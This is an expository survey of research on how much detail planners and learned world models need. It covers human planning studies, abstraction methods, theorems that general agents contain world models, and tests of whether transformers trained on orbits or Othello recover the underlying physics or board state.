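To test whether people just remember whatever lay near their path, Ho and colleagues designed four more mazes with obstacles that were far from the best route but affected the choice of route. The obstacles disappeared as soon as participants began to move, which forced them to plan in advance. Afterward, participants had to say which of two locations had held an obstacle. The formula predicted their accuracy and confidence.

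Two control groups answered the same questions without having planned anything. One group looked at the same patterns, for as long as the original participants had, while waiting for a red dot to appear. The other followed a trail of crumbs along the original participants' routes. The two groups' answers showed that seeing the maze and walking through it do not fully explain what the original participants remembered.

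Memory is only indirect evidence of what people represent while they plan. In another version of the experiment, the obstacles stayed hidden until participants moved the mouse over them, so the researchers could watch the selection as it happened. People tended to uncover the obstacles that the formula selected, and to look at them for longer. Ho and colleagues also tested ten alternative predictors, including distance from the path and the number of times a standard search program ran into each obstacle. On each of nine measures of behavior, removing value-guided construal from the combined statistical model caused the largest or second-largest drop in fit of any predictor.

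People make the same kind of selection when they predict physical events. In an experiment from Shin and Gerstenberg's *Learning what matters*, a block slid down a ramp and stopped at one of four positions, two on each side of a finish line. The block's friction and the ramp's friction both affected where it stopped, but one of them alone determined whether it crossed the line. Participants practiced predicting whether it would cross, and saw each of the four combinations of block and ramp friction four times.

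The researchers then unexpectedly asked for the exact position. When the block had stopped next to the line and participants wrongly chose a neighboring position, they picked the one on the correct side of the line about 90% of the time. For another group, the researchers moved the line one position farther along but kept the videos otherwise the same. This group was more likely to mistake the second position for the third than for the first, the reverse of the earlier pattern. The question had evidently shaped what participants learned, and the missing detail led to errors when the question changed.

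A person can also misjudge whether a detail deserves attention. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) adds a term for habits of attention to value-guided construal. Its example is a driver from southern California who has learned to ignore ice. In the simulation, ice makes a car slip sideways 40% of the time, and the best policy avoids both icy patches on the road. A simulated driver with a moderate bias against noticing ice drove over the first patch but avoided the second. With ten times the bias, the driver crossed both and risked sliding into parked cars. Because the drivers were simulated, the result illustrates the harm a bad simplification can do but doesn't measure how often people make one.

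### Adding an object when the simulation reaches it

The difficulty with value-guided construal is that calculating $U(\pi_c)$ requires testing the plan against the real task with every obstacle in place. Ho and colleagues' program did this for every possible construal. Seven obstacles give $2^7=128$ construals, which is manageable, but fifty objects would give more than a quadrillion. A person who could do all that work would not need to simplify. Ho and colleagues use the formula as a standard for judging people's choices and do not say how people make those choices.

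Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, make this objection and propose a way around it. Their Just-in-Time model never compares construals. It begins one simulation with almost nothing in it and adds objects along the way. At the start, it represents only the moving object, the goal and anything common to every scene. It then repeats four steps:

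1. It simulates the next moment using only the objects represented so far.
2. It checks the part of the real scene around the simulated position for anything the moving object is about to hit.
3. It adds any such object to the representation, so that the simulation can take it into account.
4. It may drop objects that have not mattered for a while, with a probability that depends on how long ago it added them.

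In a maze, the model first plans a route as if the only barrier were the central cross that appears in every maze. It then follows this route in simulation, checking one square ahead. If the next square contains an obstacle, the model adds the obstacle to its representation and plans again from there. It never adds obstacles that lie off the simulated route, and it does not have to determine that they are irrelevant.

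The second task is to predict where a ball will land after falling through fixed obstacles. A physics engine with random error simulates the fall, and the model adds any obstacle within a small circle around the simulated ball. The random error represents people's uncertainty about where the ball starts and how it will bounce.

Chen and colleagues reanalyzed the maze data from Ho and colleagues and ran new experiments with the falling ball. They compared their model with the best-fitting version of value-guided construal, in which people can revise the construal while they plan. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and what people did.

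| Behavior | Just-in-Time | Value-guided construal |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling maze obstacles | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Uncovering obstacles with the mouse, original mazes | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Uncovering obstacles with the mouse, later mazes | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Recalling obstacles around a falling ball | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Recalling obstacles chosen to separate the models | 0.84 | −0.65 |

The memory results in the first and fourth rows are close because the two models usually select the same objects. For the last row, the researchers built scenes where the models select different objects. Some obstacles were certain to touch the ball but did not affect which of five buckets it landed in. Others did affect the bucket but had only about a 50% chance of touching the ball. Value-guided construal predicts that people will remember the second kind better and ignore the first, since leaving the first kind out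 gives the same answer. The 50 participants remembered the first kind better, as the Just-in-Time model predicted. The researchers had fitted both models to the earlier experiment and did not adjust them for this one.

This is strong evidence about how people build their simplifications. It also means the simplifications are not optimal by the value-guided standard, because people use memory on obstacles that don't affect the answer. Finding out in advance which obstacles those are would take much more effort.

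Chen and colleagues generated 40 random mazes and scored each method by the length of its route, the amount of searching it did and the number of objects it represented. The Just-in-Time model scored best under most combinations of penalties for searching and memory use. Value-guided construal scored best only when searching had no penalty and memory use had a low one. When the penalty was high for searching and low for memory use, including every object from the start scored best because it avoids repeated planning. A fourth method, which planned with a random selection of objects, never scored best. The Just-in-Time model also represented fewer objects than value-guided construal on average. Value-guided construal keeps an obstacle that blocks an otherwise attractive route, whereas the Just-in-Time model misses it if the simulation happens to go another way.

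The reply to the objection works because the scene stores the detail. In both tasks, the model can look at any object when it needs to, and objects affect each other only when they are close. Neither condition always holds in a household. If a timer on the far wall controls the bolt on the door, a scan of the area around the robot's simulated hand won't find the timer. A robot planning for a kitchen it can't currently see has to search its memory instead, and someone must already have decided what to store there. Chen and colleagues suggest that the same kind of search could work in imagination and memory, and that past experience could supply a good starting representation in familiar places. Their experiments tested neither suggestion. Apart from one moving object to follow, the scenes were also static, and they had only a few relevant obstacles.

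### Starting coarse and refining

A learner that practices a task many times can also avoid choosing the right level of detail in advance by starting with a crude model and refining it when the missing detail starts to matter. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, compares this to infants learning to walk. They seem to work first on staying upright and reaching a parent, and attend to finer points only when more practice at that level stops helping.

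Rosas makes the idea precise by splitting the error in a learner's value estimates into two parts:

$$\lVert \text{estimated values}-\text{optimal values}\rVert_\infty\;\le\;\frac{\text{learning error}+\text{abstraction error}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left-hand side is the largest error over all states. The learning error measures how far the learner is from solving the simplified problem. The abstraction error measures how much the simplification distorts the real problem, using distances similar to the bisimulation metric. If $\gamma=0.9$, the learning error is 0.5 and the abstraction error is 0.1, the bound is 6, and further learning alone could reduce it to 1. Once the learning error has fallen to 0.1, the bound is 2, and even eliminating the learning error would only halve it. Rosas's rule is to refine the abstraction when the learning error has fallen to about the size of the abstraction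 error.

Rate-distortion theory supplies the series of finer abstractions. Each one minimizes

$$I(\bar S;S)+\lambda\,I(\bar A;S,A\mid\bar S)+\beta\,\bar\Delta,$$

where $\bar S$ and $\bar A$ are the simplified state and action, and $\bar\Delta$ is the average distance between a real state-action pair and the pair that represents it. The first term counts bits about states and the second counts bits about actions. The weight $\lambda$ sets their relative price. Raising $\beta$ makes distortion more expensive compared with bits, so the learner begins with a small $\beta$ and increases it each time the rule calls for more detail.

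Counting actions separately from states is useful because the two can need different amounts of detail. In the Taxi environment, for example, picking up and dropping off a passenger matter only in particular situations, so most of the savings came from merging actions. In a version of the Four Rooms maze, most of the savings came from merging states.

Rosas compared the abstractions at the first point where each learner's policy became optimal. By an information-based count, the learner was then using 32% of the state-action pairs in Four Rooms, 16% in Taxi and 13% in DoorKey, where the agent has to fetch a key to open a door. Exact bisimulation merged nothing in any of the three. An extension that also matches different actions with equivalent effects kept 95%, 33% and 20%. The adaptive method can go further because it allows errors in the values as long as the resulting policy is still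 good. But coarse models were not always adequate. In Taxi, performance improved only after the learner reached relatively detailed abstractions.

A version of the objection about needing the full model applies here too. Before the method can compress anything, it has to estimate how different each pair of states and actions is, and these distances are defined using the full rewards and transitions. This is practical in environments with a few thousand state-action pairs. For larger problems, Rosas proposes estimating the distances from samples, which remains future work.

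### Longer steps permit coarser states

How much detail a planner needs also depends on how much time each step of its plan covers. *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (Huang, Freed and Choset, 2026) gives the example of driving to a grocery store. A driver who plans turn by turn has to track the current lane, since a left turn may be impossible from the wrong one. If the driver can treat "drive to the store" as a single step, the plan needs only a rough location in the city, because choosing lanes is part of the skill of driving.

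They define a version of bisimulation for such skills. Two states may share a class only if the same skills are available in both and if, for every available skill $z$ and every class $G$,

$$\mathbb{E}[R_z\mid s_1]=\mathbb{E}[R_z\mid s_2]\quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\tau}\mathbf{1}\{s'\in G\}\mid s_1,z\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\tau}\mathbf{1}\{s'\in G\}\mid s_2,z\big].$$

$R_z$ is the discounted reward collected while the skill runs, $\tau$ is the number of steps it takes, and $s'$ is the state where it ends. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if $s'$ is in $G$ and 0 otherwise. If every skill is a single action, this reduces to ordinary bisimulation.

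In the room, ordinary bisimulation needed four classes for the first task, because it had to separate (left, open) from (right, shut). Suppose the planner instead chooses between two ten-step skills. One takes the robot to the right with the door open and keeps it there, and the other takes it to the left with the door shut and keeps it there. From either of the two states, the first skill earns nothing for one step and then 1 per step, and the second earns nothing. Each skill also reaches the same end state from both, so the planner can merge (left, open) and (right, shut), which leaves three classes. The skills still have to check where the robot is and whether the door is open, so that detail has moved from the planner to the skills.

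Huang and colleagues proved that any abstraction valid for a set of short skills remains valid when those skills are joined end to end into longer ones. The coarsest valid abstraction for the longer skills is therefore at least as coarse as the coarsest one for the short skills, and it may be coarser, as it is for the driver.

They tested this in AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot must find its way through a maze. They trained separate models with skills of 5, 10, 16 and 20 steps and added noise to the abstract state to limit how many bits it could carry. When the limit was high, all the models planned about equally well. As they lowered it, the model with 5-step skills failed first and the one with 20-step skills failed last.

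The researchers then trained small networks to recover facts about the robot from the abstract states. States for 20-step skills held about 56 bits, and those for 5-step skills in a less restricted model held about 121. Yet the networks recovered the robot's position more accurately from the smaller states, explaining 98% of its variation compared with 90% from the larger ones. The information missing from the smaller states was mostly detail about the joints and their speeds, which affects the next few steps but has little effect on where the robot is 20 steps later.

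On a wider set of tasks, the method succeeded in 60% of attempts on average, second to the best of six methods that learn without a world model, which averaged 71%. The method did worst at moving a cube with a robot arm, where it succeeded in 25% of attempts and the best alternative in 68%. It used only 5-step skills there, so the experiment doesn't test whether longer skills would let a planner ignore as much detail when a robot handles objects as when it only walks.

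## How wide a range of goals forces a full model?

Even if a learner uses only a few variables for each problem, it must know more in total as its problems become more varied, and eventually it may have to know the whole environment. Several theorems help to establish how varied the problems must be before this happens.

### Fewer and fewer acceptable models

A value-equivalent model need only match the environment's value updates for a chosen set of policies and functions. Grimm and colleagues calculated how fast the space of such models shrinks as that set grows. They assumed that the learner already knows the rewards and has to learn only the transitions. For the room, the transitions are 48 rows of 16 probabilities. Each row sums to 1, so it has 15 free numbers, and the whole model has 720.

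Now suppose the model must agree with the room for $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent value functions. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, the number of free numbers that remain is at most

$$|S|\,\big(|S||A|-mk\big).$$

A value function is independent if it isn't a weighted sum of the others. A task that gives a reward of 2 wherever another gives 1 therefore doesn't add an independent value function, because it only doubles every value. The room has three actions, so $m$ can be at most 3, for example with three policies that each repeat a different action.

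| Independent value functions, $k$ | Free numbers left, at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | 720 |
| 4 | 576 |
| 8 | 384 |
| 16 | 0 |

The first function seems to remove nothing because the formula ignores the rule that each row sums to 1. At $k=16$, only the true model is left, so a learner that cannot represent it has no acceptable model.

The formula multiplies policies by functions, so too few of either leaves part of the model unconstrained. If the robot's policies never toggle the lamp, $m$ is at most 2 and the bound is still 256 at $k=16$, because the model can be wrong about what toggling the lamp does.

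Which functions the set contains matters more than how many. If neither the rewards nor the policies depend on the wallpaper, states that differ only in wallpaper always have the same value. At most eight such value functions are independent, so a designer could add thousands of these tasks without lowering the bound below 384. The true figure for the room is 48, because each action has one certain outcome. A model that gets the position, door and lamp right can vary only in the probability it gives to dark wallpaper on the next step, which is one number for each of the 48 rows.

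### Reading probabilities from an agent's bets

In *General agents contain world models*, Jonathan Richens and three colleagues at Google DeepMind start from the agent's competence instead of agreement on values. They assume an environment with at least two actions and finitely many states, all visible to the agent. The transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions without randomness.

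A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. An agent has failure rate $\delta$ up to depth $n$ if, for every goal of depth $n$ or less, its chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best possible chance. With $\delta=0.1$, an agent must succeed at least 45% of the time at a goal that the best policy achieves 50% of the time.

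The proof uses goals that force the agent to bet on how often an action will succeed. Suppose the room's door sticks, so that toggling it from a certain state opens it with a probability $P$ that we want to discover. We give the robot a goal that involves ten attempts from that state and can be achieved in two ways. The robot can cross the room first, in which case the door must open at most $k$ times, or toggle the lamp first, in which case the door must open more than $k$ times. The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so its first action is a bet on whether the count will exceed $k$.

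If $P=0.3$, the chance of at most two openings is 38% and the chance of at most three is 65%. The best policy therefore bets on "more than $k$" when $k$ is 2 or less, and on "at most $k$" when $k$ is 3 or more. We can estimate $P$ as $3/10$ by observing where the policy switches.

An imperfect agent may switch early or late, but a badly wrong bet would exceed its failure rate. Each attempt adds two sub-goals, one for returning to the state and acting and one for the outcome, and the opening action adds another. Ten attempts therefore have a depth of 21. Richens and colleagues proved that the error in the estimate $\hat P$ is at most

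$$|\hat P-P|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P=0.5$ and $\delta=0.1$, this gives:

| Goal depth, $n$ | Attempts | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5 | 0.24 |
| 101 | 50 | 0.075 |
| 1,001 | 500 | 0.024 |

Depth can make up for poor performance. An agent with $\delta=0.9$ may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy, but its error is at most 0.071 if $\delta$ stays at 0.9 up to depth 1,001. The bound is zero for transitions that are certain or impossible, so those estimates are exact.

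The theorem concerns the information in an agent's policy, so an agent trained without a separate component that makes predictions can still satisfy it. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent can't become general without learning a model, but this gives no reason to expect an agent with an explicit model to do better. Anyone extracting the model must also know which goal the agent is pursuing because, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out, the same behavior is consistent with many pairings of a model with a goal.

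Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them, but the estimates still improved as the agents became more capable.

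These errors are larger than they look, because the true probabilities average only 0.05. Each action has twenty possible outcomes whose probabilities sum to 1, and the error is averaged over every combination of state, action and outcome. Guessing zero every time would therefore give an average error of 0.05. The agents also planned with explicit models that the researchers had built in, so the experiment tests whether choices reveal a model that is known to be there, not how well the method works on an agent trained without one.

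### What a capable agent can leave out

As $P$ falls, the error bound shrinks more slowly than $P$ does, so it is weak for rare events. For $P=0.001$, $n=101$ and $\delta=0.1$, the bound allows an error of up to 0.0047, nearly five times $P$, so an agent can meet the standard while treating the event as impossible. For example, if a robot's grip fails once in a thousand lifts, goals that involve fifty lifts don't require the robot to know this. The bound doesn't fall to 0.001 until the depth reaches about 2,200, or 1,100 attempts. The goals also count only successes and failures, so a failure that breaks a mug counts the same as any other.

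An agent whose goals all concern the next step can leave even more out of its model. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent's choices place no limit on any transition probability, even if it always chooses the best action. Suppose its goal is for the door to be open one step from now, and it toggles the door. This shows that no other action was more likely to work, but every action might have had the same chance of success, and that chance could be anything from 0 to 1. We can learn more from deeper goals because they let us compare one probability with many thresholds.

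Few real agents will have the same failure rate on every goal. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, proved that an imperfect agent can't do so over unlimited depths if its action depends only on its goal and the current state. For any failure rate below 1, some sufficiently deep goal makes the agent fail more often than that. The theorem of Richens and colleagues still applies to such an agent up to a fixed depth, but we can't use it to show that the agent's model is arbitrarily accurate by letting the depth $n$ grow.

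Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. If the agent does well on them, its choices determine that transition's probability, with one error term proportional to $1/n$ and another to $\delta$. The agent may still be completely wrong about the rest of the environment. The test requires the true probability as a reference, so it is suited to auditing an agent in a known environment.

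A maze with 625 states illustrates the result. The agent regularly took a nearly optimal route to a key and a door when they were placed at transitions that had passed the test, but it wandered and often got stuck in loops when a pen and paper were placed at transitions that had failed. A single agent can thus have an accurate model of one part of its environment and a useless model of another.

Nayebi (2026) proved in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that even a perfect transition function doesn't generally determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose the robot can push or pull the door, and each works half the time. In one room, a swollen hinge blocks both at the same moments. In another, separate faults block them independently. The two rooms have the same transition table, but after a failed push, the chance that a pull would have worked is zero in the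 first and one half in the second.

### Random choices and hidden states

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent sees the full state and never acts at random. Cifuentes (2026) removed both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

Randomness weakens the result because an agent can hedge. If it flips a coin to choose its first action, it wins every bet at least half as often as the best policy, so its failure rate is at most 0.5 and its choices reveal nothing. Cifuentes therefore requires $\delta<0.5$. For $P=0.5$, $\delta=0.1$ and depth 101, his bound on the error is 0.12, compared with 0.075 for an agent that doesn't randomize.

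He also showed that the bets can be much simpler. The original goals allow every ordering of successes and failures, whereas his have only two alternatives, such as "the door opens on the first attempt" and "the door fails to open three times in a row". If $P=0.3$, the best policy chooses three failures (probability 0.343) over one success, but one success over four failures (probability 0.240). From these two choices, we can infer that $P$ lies between about 0.276 and 0.318. With more such comparisons, the error shrinks in proportion to $\log n/n$, which is faster than the original bound does.

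The extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because the goals have no time limit, so an agent that moves at random will eventually make all the required attempts. It needs knowledge only for its opening bet, and it can achieve the goal without finding out that it has.

This makes the extension less informative about real robots, whose users usually want visible results within a reasonable time. Cifuentes notes that if goals refer to observations instead of hidden states, an optimal agent may not need to model the underlying world. He leaves open which transitions we could recover in that case.

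Nayebi answers a related question by having the agent bet on whether it will see a particular observation after carrying out particular actions. Even an agent that bets well only on average must remember enough to distinguish histories that call for opposite, confident bets. For example, if the robot shut the door and then turned away, it has to remember shutting it. If we also ask the agent to compare each prediction with lotteries of known odds, we can recover the probabilities it predicts. The result is a model of what the agent will observe, which may be much smaller than a model of everything that produces those observations.

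### Goals that never mention the wallpaper

The theorem of Richens and colleagues yields a model of every state because its goals can name any state. To see how much the result depends on this, we have to change the sixteen-state room, which breaks one of the theorem's assumptions. Nothing alters the wallpaper, so no sequence of actions leads from a light state to a dark one. Suppose instead that the wallpaper is a screen that switches between light and dark with probability $q$ on every step, whatever the robot does.

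All sixteen states are now reachable, and a goal can require the robot to bet on how often the screen switches. A robot that handles every such goal must know $q$ to within the error bound. The proof needs one goal per threshold for each transition, and there are $16\times3\times16=768$ combinations of state, action and next state. With 50 attempts per transition, only about 38,400 goals are needed. They can all have the same simple form, as long as they test every transition.

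Now suppose the goals involve only the robot's position, the door and the lamp. These three facts are Markov on their own, so we can treat them as a complete environment with eight states. This environment meets the theorem's assumptions, and about 9,600 goals determine its transition function. But these goals reveal nothing about $q$, because the robot can follow the same policy and succeed equally often whatever $q$ is. They therefore appear to force only the eight-state model. Richens and colleagues do not state this conclusion, which is an inference from their theorem.

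Two published results come close to the inference about the room. Nayebi argues that no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish internal states that its goals never test. He also proved that if two agents make almost no errors on the same bets, and neither remembers more than the bets require, their memories encode the same distinctions under different labels. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves that an agent that reliably achieves a limited set of intended outcomes must have a model of the actions that achieve them. This result limits which actions the model covers, whereas the inference about the room merges states.

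The inference fails if the dropped variable influences the others. If the door stuck only when the screen was dark, the position, door and lamp would no longer be Markov on their own. A robot with goals about the door would have to model the screen, even though none of its goals involved it. A variable can be dropped only if it doesn't affect, directly or through other variables, any outcome that determines whether a goal is met.

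### What each position can claim

Supporters of detailed physical modelling can claim that an agent able to pursue deep goals about any state must have learned nearly everything about how those states change, but the theorem takes the list of states as given. If the state omits the friction of a mug's glaze, an agent can have a complete model in the theorem's sense and still drop the mug. The theorem also doesn't favor reconstructing images, since it applies to any policy that performs well enough.

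A designer who needs only one task has much less to learn. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) measures how much we learn about an unknown environment from the best policy for a single reward function. If all possible transition probabilities are equally likely in advance, the answer is exactly $|S|\log_2|A|$ bits, for any reward that isn't the same in every state. With 16 states and 3 actions, this is about 25 bits, whereas listing one next state for each of the room's 48 rows takes 192. Harwood and colleagues also object that the goals used by Richens and colleagues feel "unnatural", since people seldom ask a robot to make a door open at most three times in ten.

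This objection helps the case for shared structure. Most household goals concern things a robot can change, such as doors, lamps and dishes, so the goals it faces are closer to the set that forces eight states than to the one that forces sixteen. Causal dynamics learning would also produce the eight-state model. The theorems support this choice only if the designer has predicted the range of goals correctly, because a single family of goals about the screen would require all sixteen states.

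The theorems set a minimum on what an agent must know in advance, but it needn't use all of that knowledge at once, so it can still build a separate model for each problem. In Khetarpal and colleagues' simulated tabletop tasks, an agent that considered only the actions likely to work in each situation searched fewer possibilities and earned more reward than one that used a full model.

The bets in these proofs force the agent to commit with its first action, before it can try the door. A robot allowed to test the door a few times before deciding could start with no estimate of $P$ and still choose well. Testing the environment can therefore replace stored knowledge when the robot has time to do so and a wrong first move does no harm.

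## Does accurate prediction recover the laws of physics?

The theorems about general agents concern transition probabilities, not how an agent represents them. An agent could predict a planet's next position with equal accuracy from a table of past orbits, a rule about ellipses or Newton's law of gravity. The difference matters for physical fidelity because only Newton's law also gives the force on the planet and applies to a falling apple.

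In astronomy, accurate prediction came before the law. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which allowed very precise predictions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law for the force between two bodies of masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $G$ is a constant. Some researchers hope that a network with enough data to predict will take the same step, from good forecasts to the law behind them.

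### An orbit predictor that had not learned gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, put this hope to the test. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded every body's position at intervals of a week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so that an orbit became a sequence of tokens, much like a text. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next token. It had 109 million parameters and 20 billion tokens of training data. On new solar systems, its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. ($R^2$ is the share of the variation that a prediction explains. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.)

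The researchers devised the inductive bias probe to test whether the network had also learned Newton's variables. The probe assumes that how a learner generalizes from a few examples depends on which situations it treats as alike.

We can illustrate the probe with the four-fact room. Suppose a network has learned to predict sequences of events there. We toss a coin to label each of the sixteen states 0 or 1, train the network further on a few labelled histories, and let it label the rest. Then we repeat this with many new sets of labels. If the network relies on the four facts, it should give the same label to any two histories that end in the same state, and often give different labels to histories that end in different states. The probe measures these two tendencies separately:

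$$\text{respecting states}=\Pr\big[\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\,\big|\,\phi(x)=\phi(x')\big],$$

$$\text{distinguishing states}=1-\Pr\big[\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\,\big|\,\phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big].$$

Here $\hat m_D(x)$ is the network's label for history $x$ after training on the labelled set $D$, and $\phi(x)$ is the true state. The researchers rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both scores are necessary because a network that gave every history the same label would score 1 for respecting states without distinguishing any of them.

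For orbits, the true state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and the labels are numbers computed from that state. The network did poorly, often giving similar answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical ones.

Vafa and colleagues then tested the network's force predictions. They trained it further on our solar system, supplying the true force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the remaining points were poor. In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran it on the network's force predictions for five samples of solar systems and got a different formula for each sample.

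| Sample | Formula that best fits the predicted force |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}+1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance, but the real force varies by a factor of nine if a planet's farthest point from its star is three times as far away as its nearest. A reference model that received the true state led to the correct law every time. Symbolic regression returns the best formula it can find even when no simple formula fits, so the table is better evidence that the network follows no single law than that it follows these five formulas.

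Doubling the mass of a light planet doubles the force on it but leaves its orbit almost unchanged, so the planet's positions contain hardly any information about its mass or the size of the force. To allow for this, the researchers included two true force values from each test system in the training data. Given the inverse-square law, those two values are enough to calculate all the others. The network also failed when the researchers trained it on pairs of bodies with comparable masses.

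### Merging positions that allow the same moves

If the network doesn't rely on the true state, it must group situations in some other way. Vafa and colleagues looked for that grouping in settings with simpler states. In one, an agent moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of five positions, and a network is given only the list of moves. A transformer's predicted moves were legal 100% of the time, but it scored only 0.48 for respecting states and 0.68 for distinguishing them.

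The board game Othello gave similar results. Players take turns placing black and white pieces on a 64-square board, and the network's only input is the square chosen on each turn. Training on millions of games taught five types of network to predict legal moves about 90% of the time, but it made all five worse at distinguishing boards. The transformer's score for distinguishing boards fell from 0.84 before this training to 0.62 after it, while its score for respecting states stayed at about 0.70.

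The networks tended to treat boards with the same legal next moves as the same. One network, trained to reconstruct the board from the list of moves, often produced a wrong board that had exactly the same legal next moves as the correct one.

The training task requires only this grouping, because distinguishing two boards with the same legal moves does not immediately help a network predict the next legal move. On the line of five positions, the three in the middle all allow every move, so the task only requires distinguishing the ends from the middle.

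This grouping isn't Markov, because after one step to the left, an agent that started in the second position is at the end of the line, but one that started in the third is not. A model that carried forward only the set of legal moves would soon make mistakes. A transformer can avoid them because it has access to the whole list of moves at every prediction. So it can answer the training question without building a description of the board that would be useful for other questions.

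### Two past positions or a hundred

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that a transformer can learn about gravitational force if its designers make different choices. They start with the 7,000 bins, each of which begins training with its own random vector, so the vectors for neighboring bins are initially no more alike than those for bins at opposite ends of the solar system. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, the best linear formula for recovering a coordinate from these vectors had an $R^2$ of only 0.86. Without an accurate representation of the planet's position, a network can't compute the planet's distance from the star or the inverse square of that distance.

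With simpler data, in which a point moves back and forth along a line, Liu and colleagues measured how this internal map depends on the number of bins, $V$, and the number of training tokens, $D$:

$$1-R^2\approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}.$$

Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally accurate map.

Vafa and colleagues had also tried supplying the coordinates as ordinary numbers, but found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to accumulating errors. Each predicted position becomes an input for the next prediction, so small mistakes grow until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. Ordinary numbers then gave more accurate predictions than bins at every amount of data they tested.

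Even so, a network that saw 100 past positions encoded the size and shape of the ellipse in its internal activity and did not represent force precisely. When the researchers cut the input to the last two positions, the result reversed. The table gives the approximate $R^2$ of the best linear formula for recovering each quantity from that activity.

| Past positions available | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
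| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

We can see why from the equation of motion. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, the planet's next position is approximately

$$\mathbf r_{t+1}\approx 2\mathbf r_t-\mathbf r_{t-1}-\Delta t^2\,\frac{GM}{\lVert\mathbf r_t\rVert^3}\,\mathbf r_t,$$

where $M$ is the star's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends its path toward the star. In the experiment, $GM=1$ and $\Delta t=0.2$, so at a distance of 1 the bend is about 0.04. A network with only two positions has to compute this bend from the planet's location, which amounts to computing the force. A network with 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue along the curve.

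The networks with long inputs predicted more accurately, especially many steps ahead. Liu and colleagues attribute this to robustness against noise. The two-position formula doubles any error in the latest position, whereas fitting an ellipse to 100 positions averages out many errors.

Physical fidelity covers both a model's variables and its predictions, and here the two criteria favor different networks. A designer who chose between these networks by their long-range accuracy would discard the one that represents force. That choice makes sense for predicting undisturbed orbits, and the ellipse is as real a fact about an orbit as the force is. But if another star passes nearby, the planet no longer follows its ellipse. A model based on forces can include the star's pull by adding one term, while a model based on ellipses has no way to include it. Liu and colleagues expect models based on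 forces to do better in unfamiliar situations, but they didn't test this.

The designers also supplied some of the physics. They limited the input to two positions because they knew that position and velocity determine motion under Newton's laws, and they had to know about force before they could look for it. They also gave every orbit the same value of $GM$. If the star's mass varied, as in the earlier experiment, the same two positions could lead to different next positions, and the network would need at least a third to tell how strong the star's pull is. The 0.999 therefore shows that the network learned how the pull varies with distance around one kind of star, which is only part of Newton's law.

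### Physics tests for video generators

The orbit experiments had only a few variables, all of them known. Video generators learn from scenes with far more variables, without being given a list of them. *World Models* concludes that current generators reproduce regularities that usually accompany physical behavior, such as objects falling, but don't enforce physical laws.

Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) ran an influential early test in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*. They filmed 66 physical events, such as a rubber duck interrupting a chain of falling dominoes, twice each from three angles, which gave 396 videos. They gave each model up to three seconds of video, or a single frame, and compared its continuation with the next five seconds of the real recording. The score measured how closely the two matched in where, when and how much movement occurred, and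 in their pixel values. They scaled it so that two real takes of the same event would score 100%, because real events also vary between takes.

The models included the first version of OpenAI's Sora, and the best of them scored 29.5%. A model's score was unrelated to how realistic its videos looked.

A low score of this kind doesn't show whether the model misread the scene, relied on the wrong law or failed to apply the right one correctly. *Apple-π* (2026) tries to separate these possibilities. It also treats as still open the question of whether video generators internalize physical laws or replay visual regularities, citing Kang and colleagues' earlier paper on the subject, *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*.

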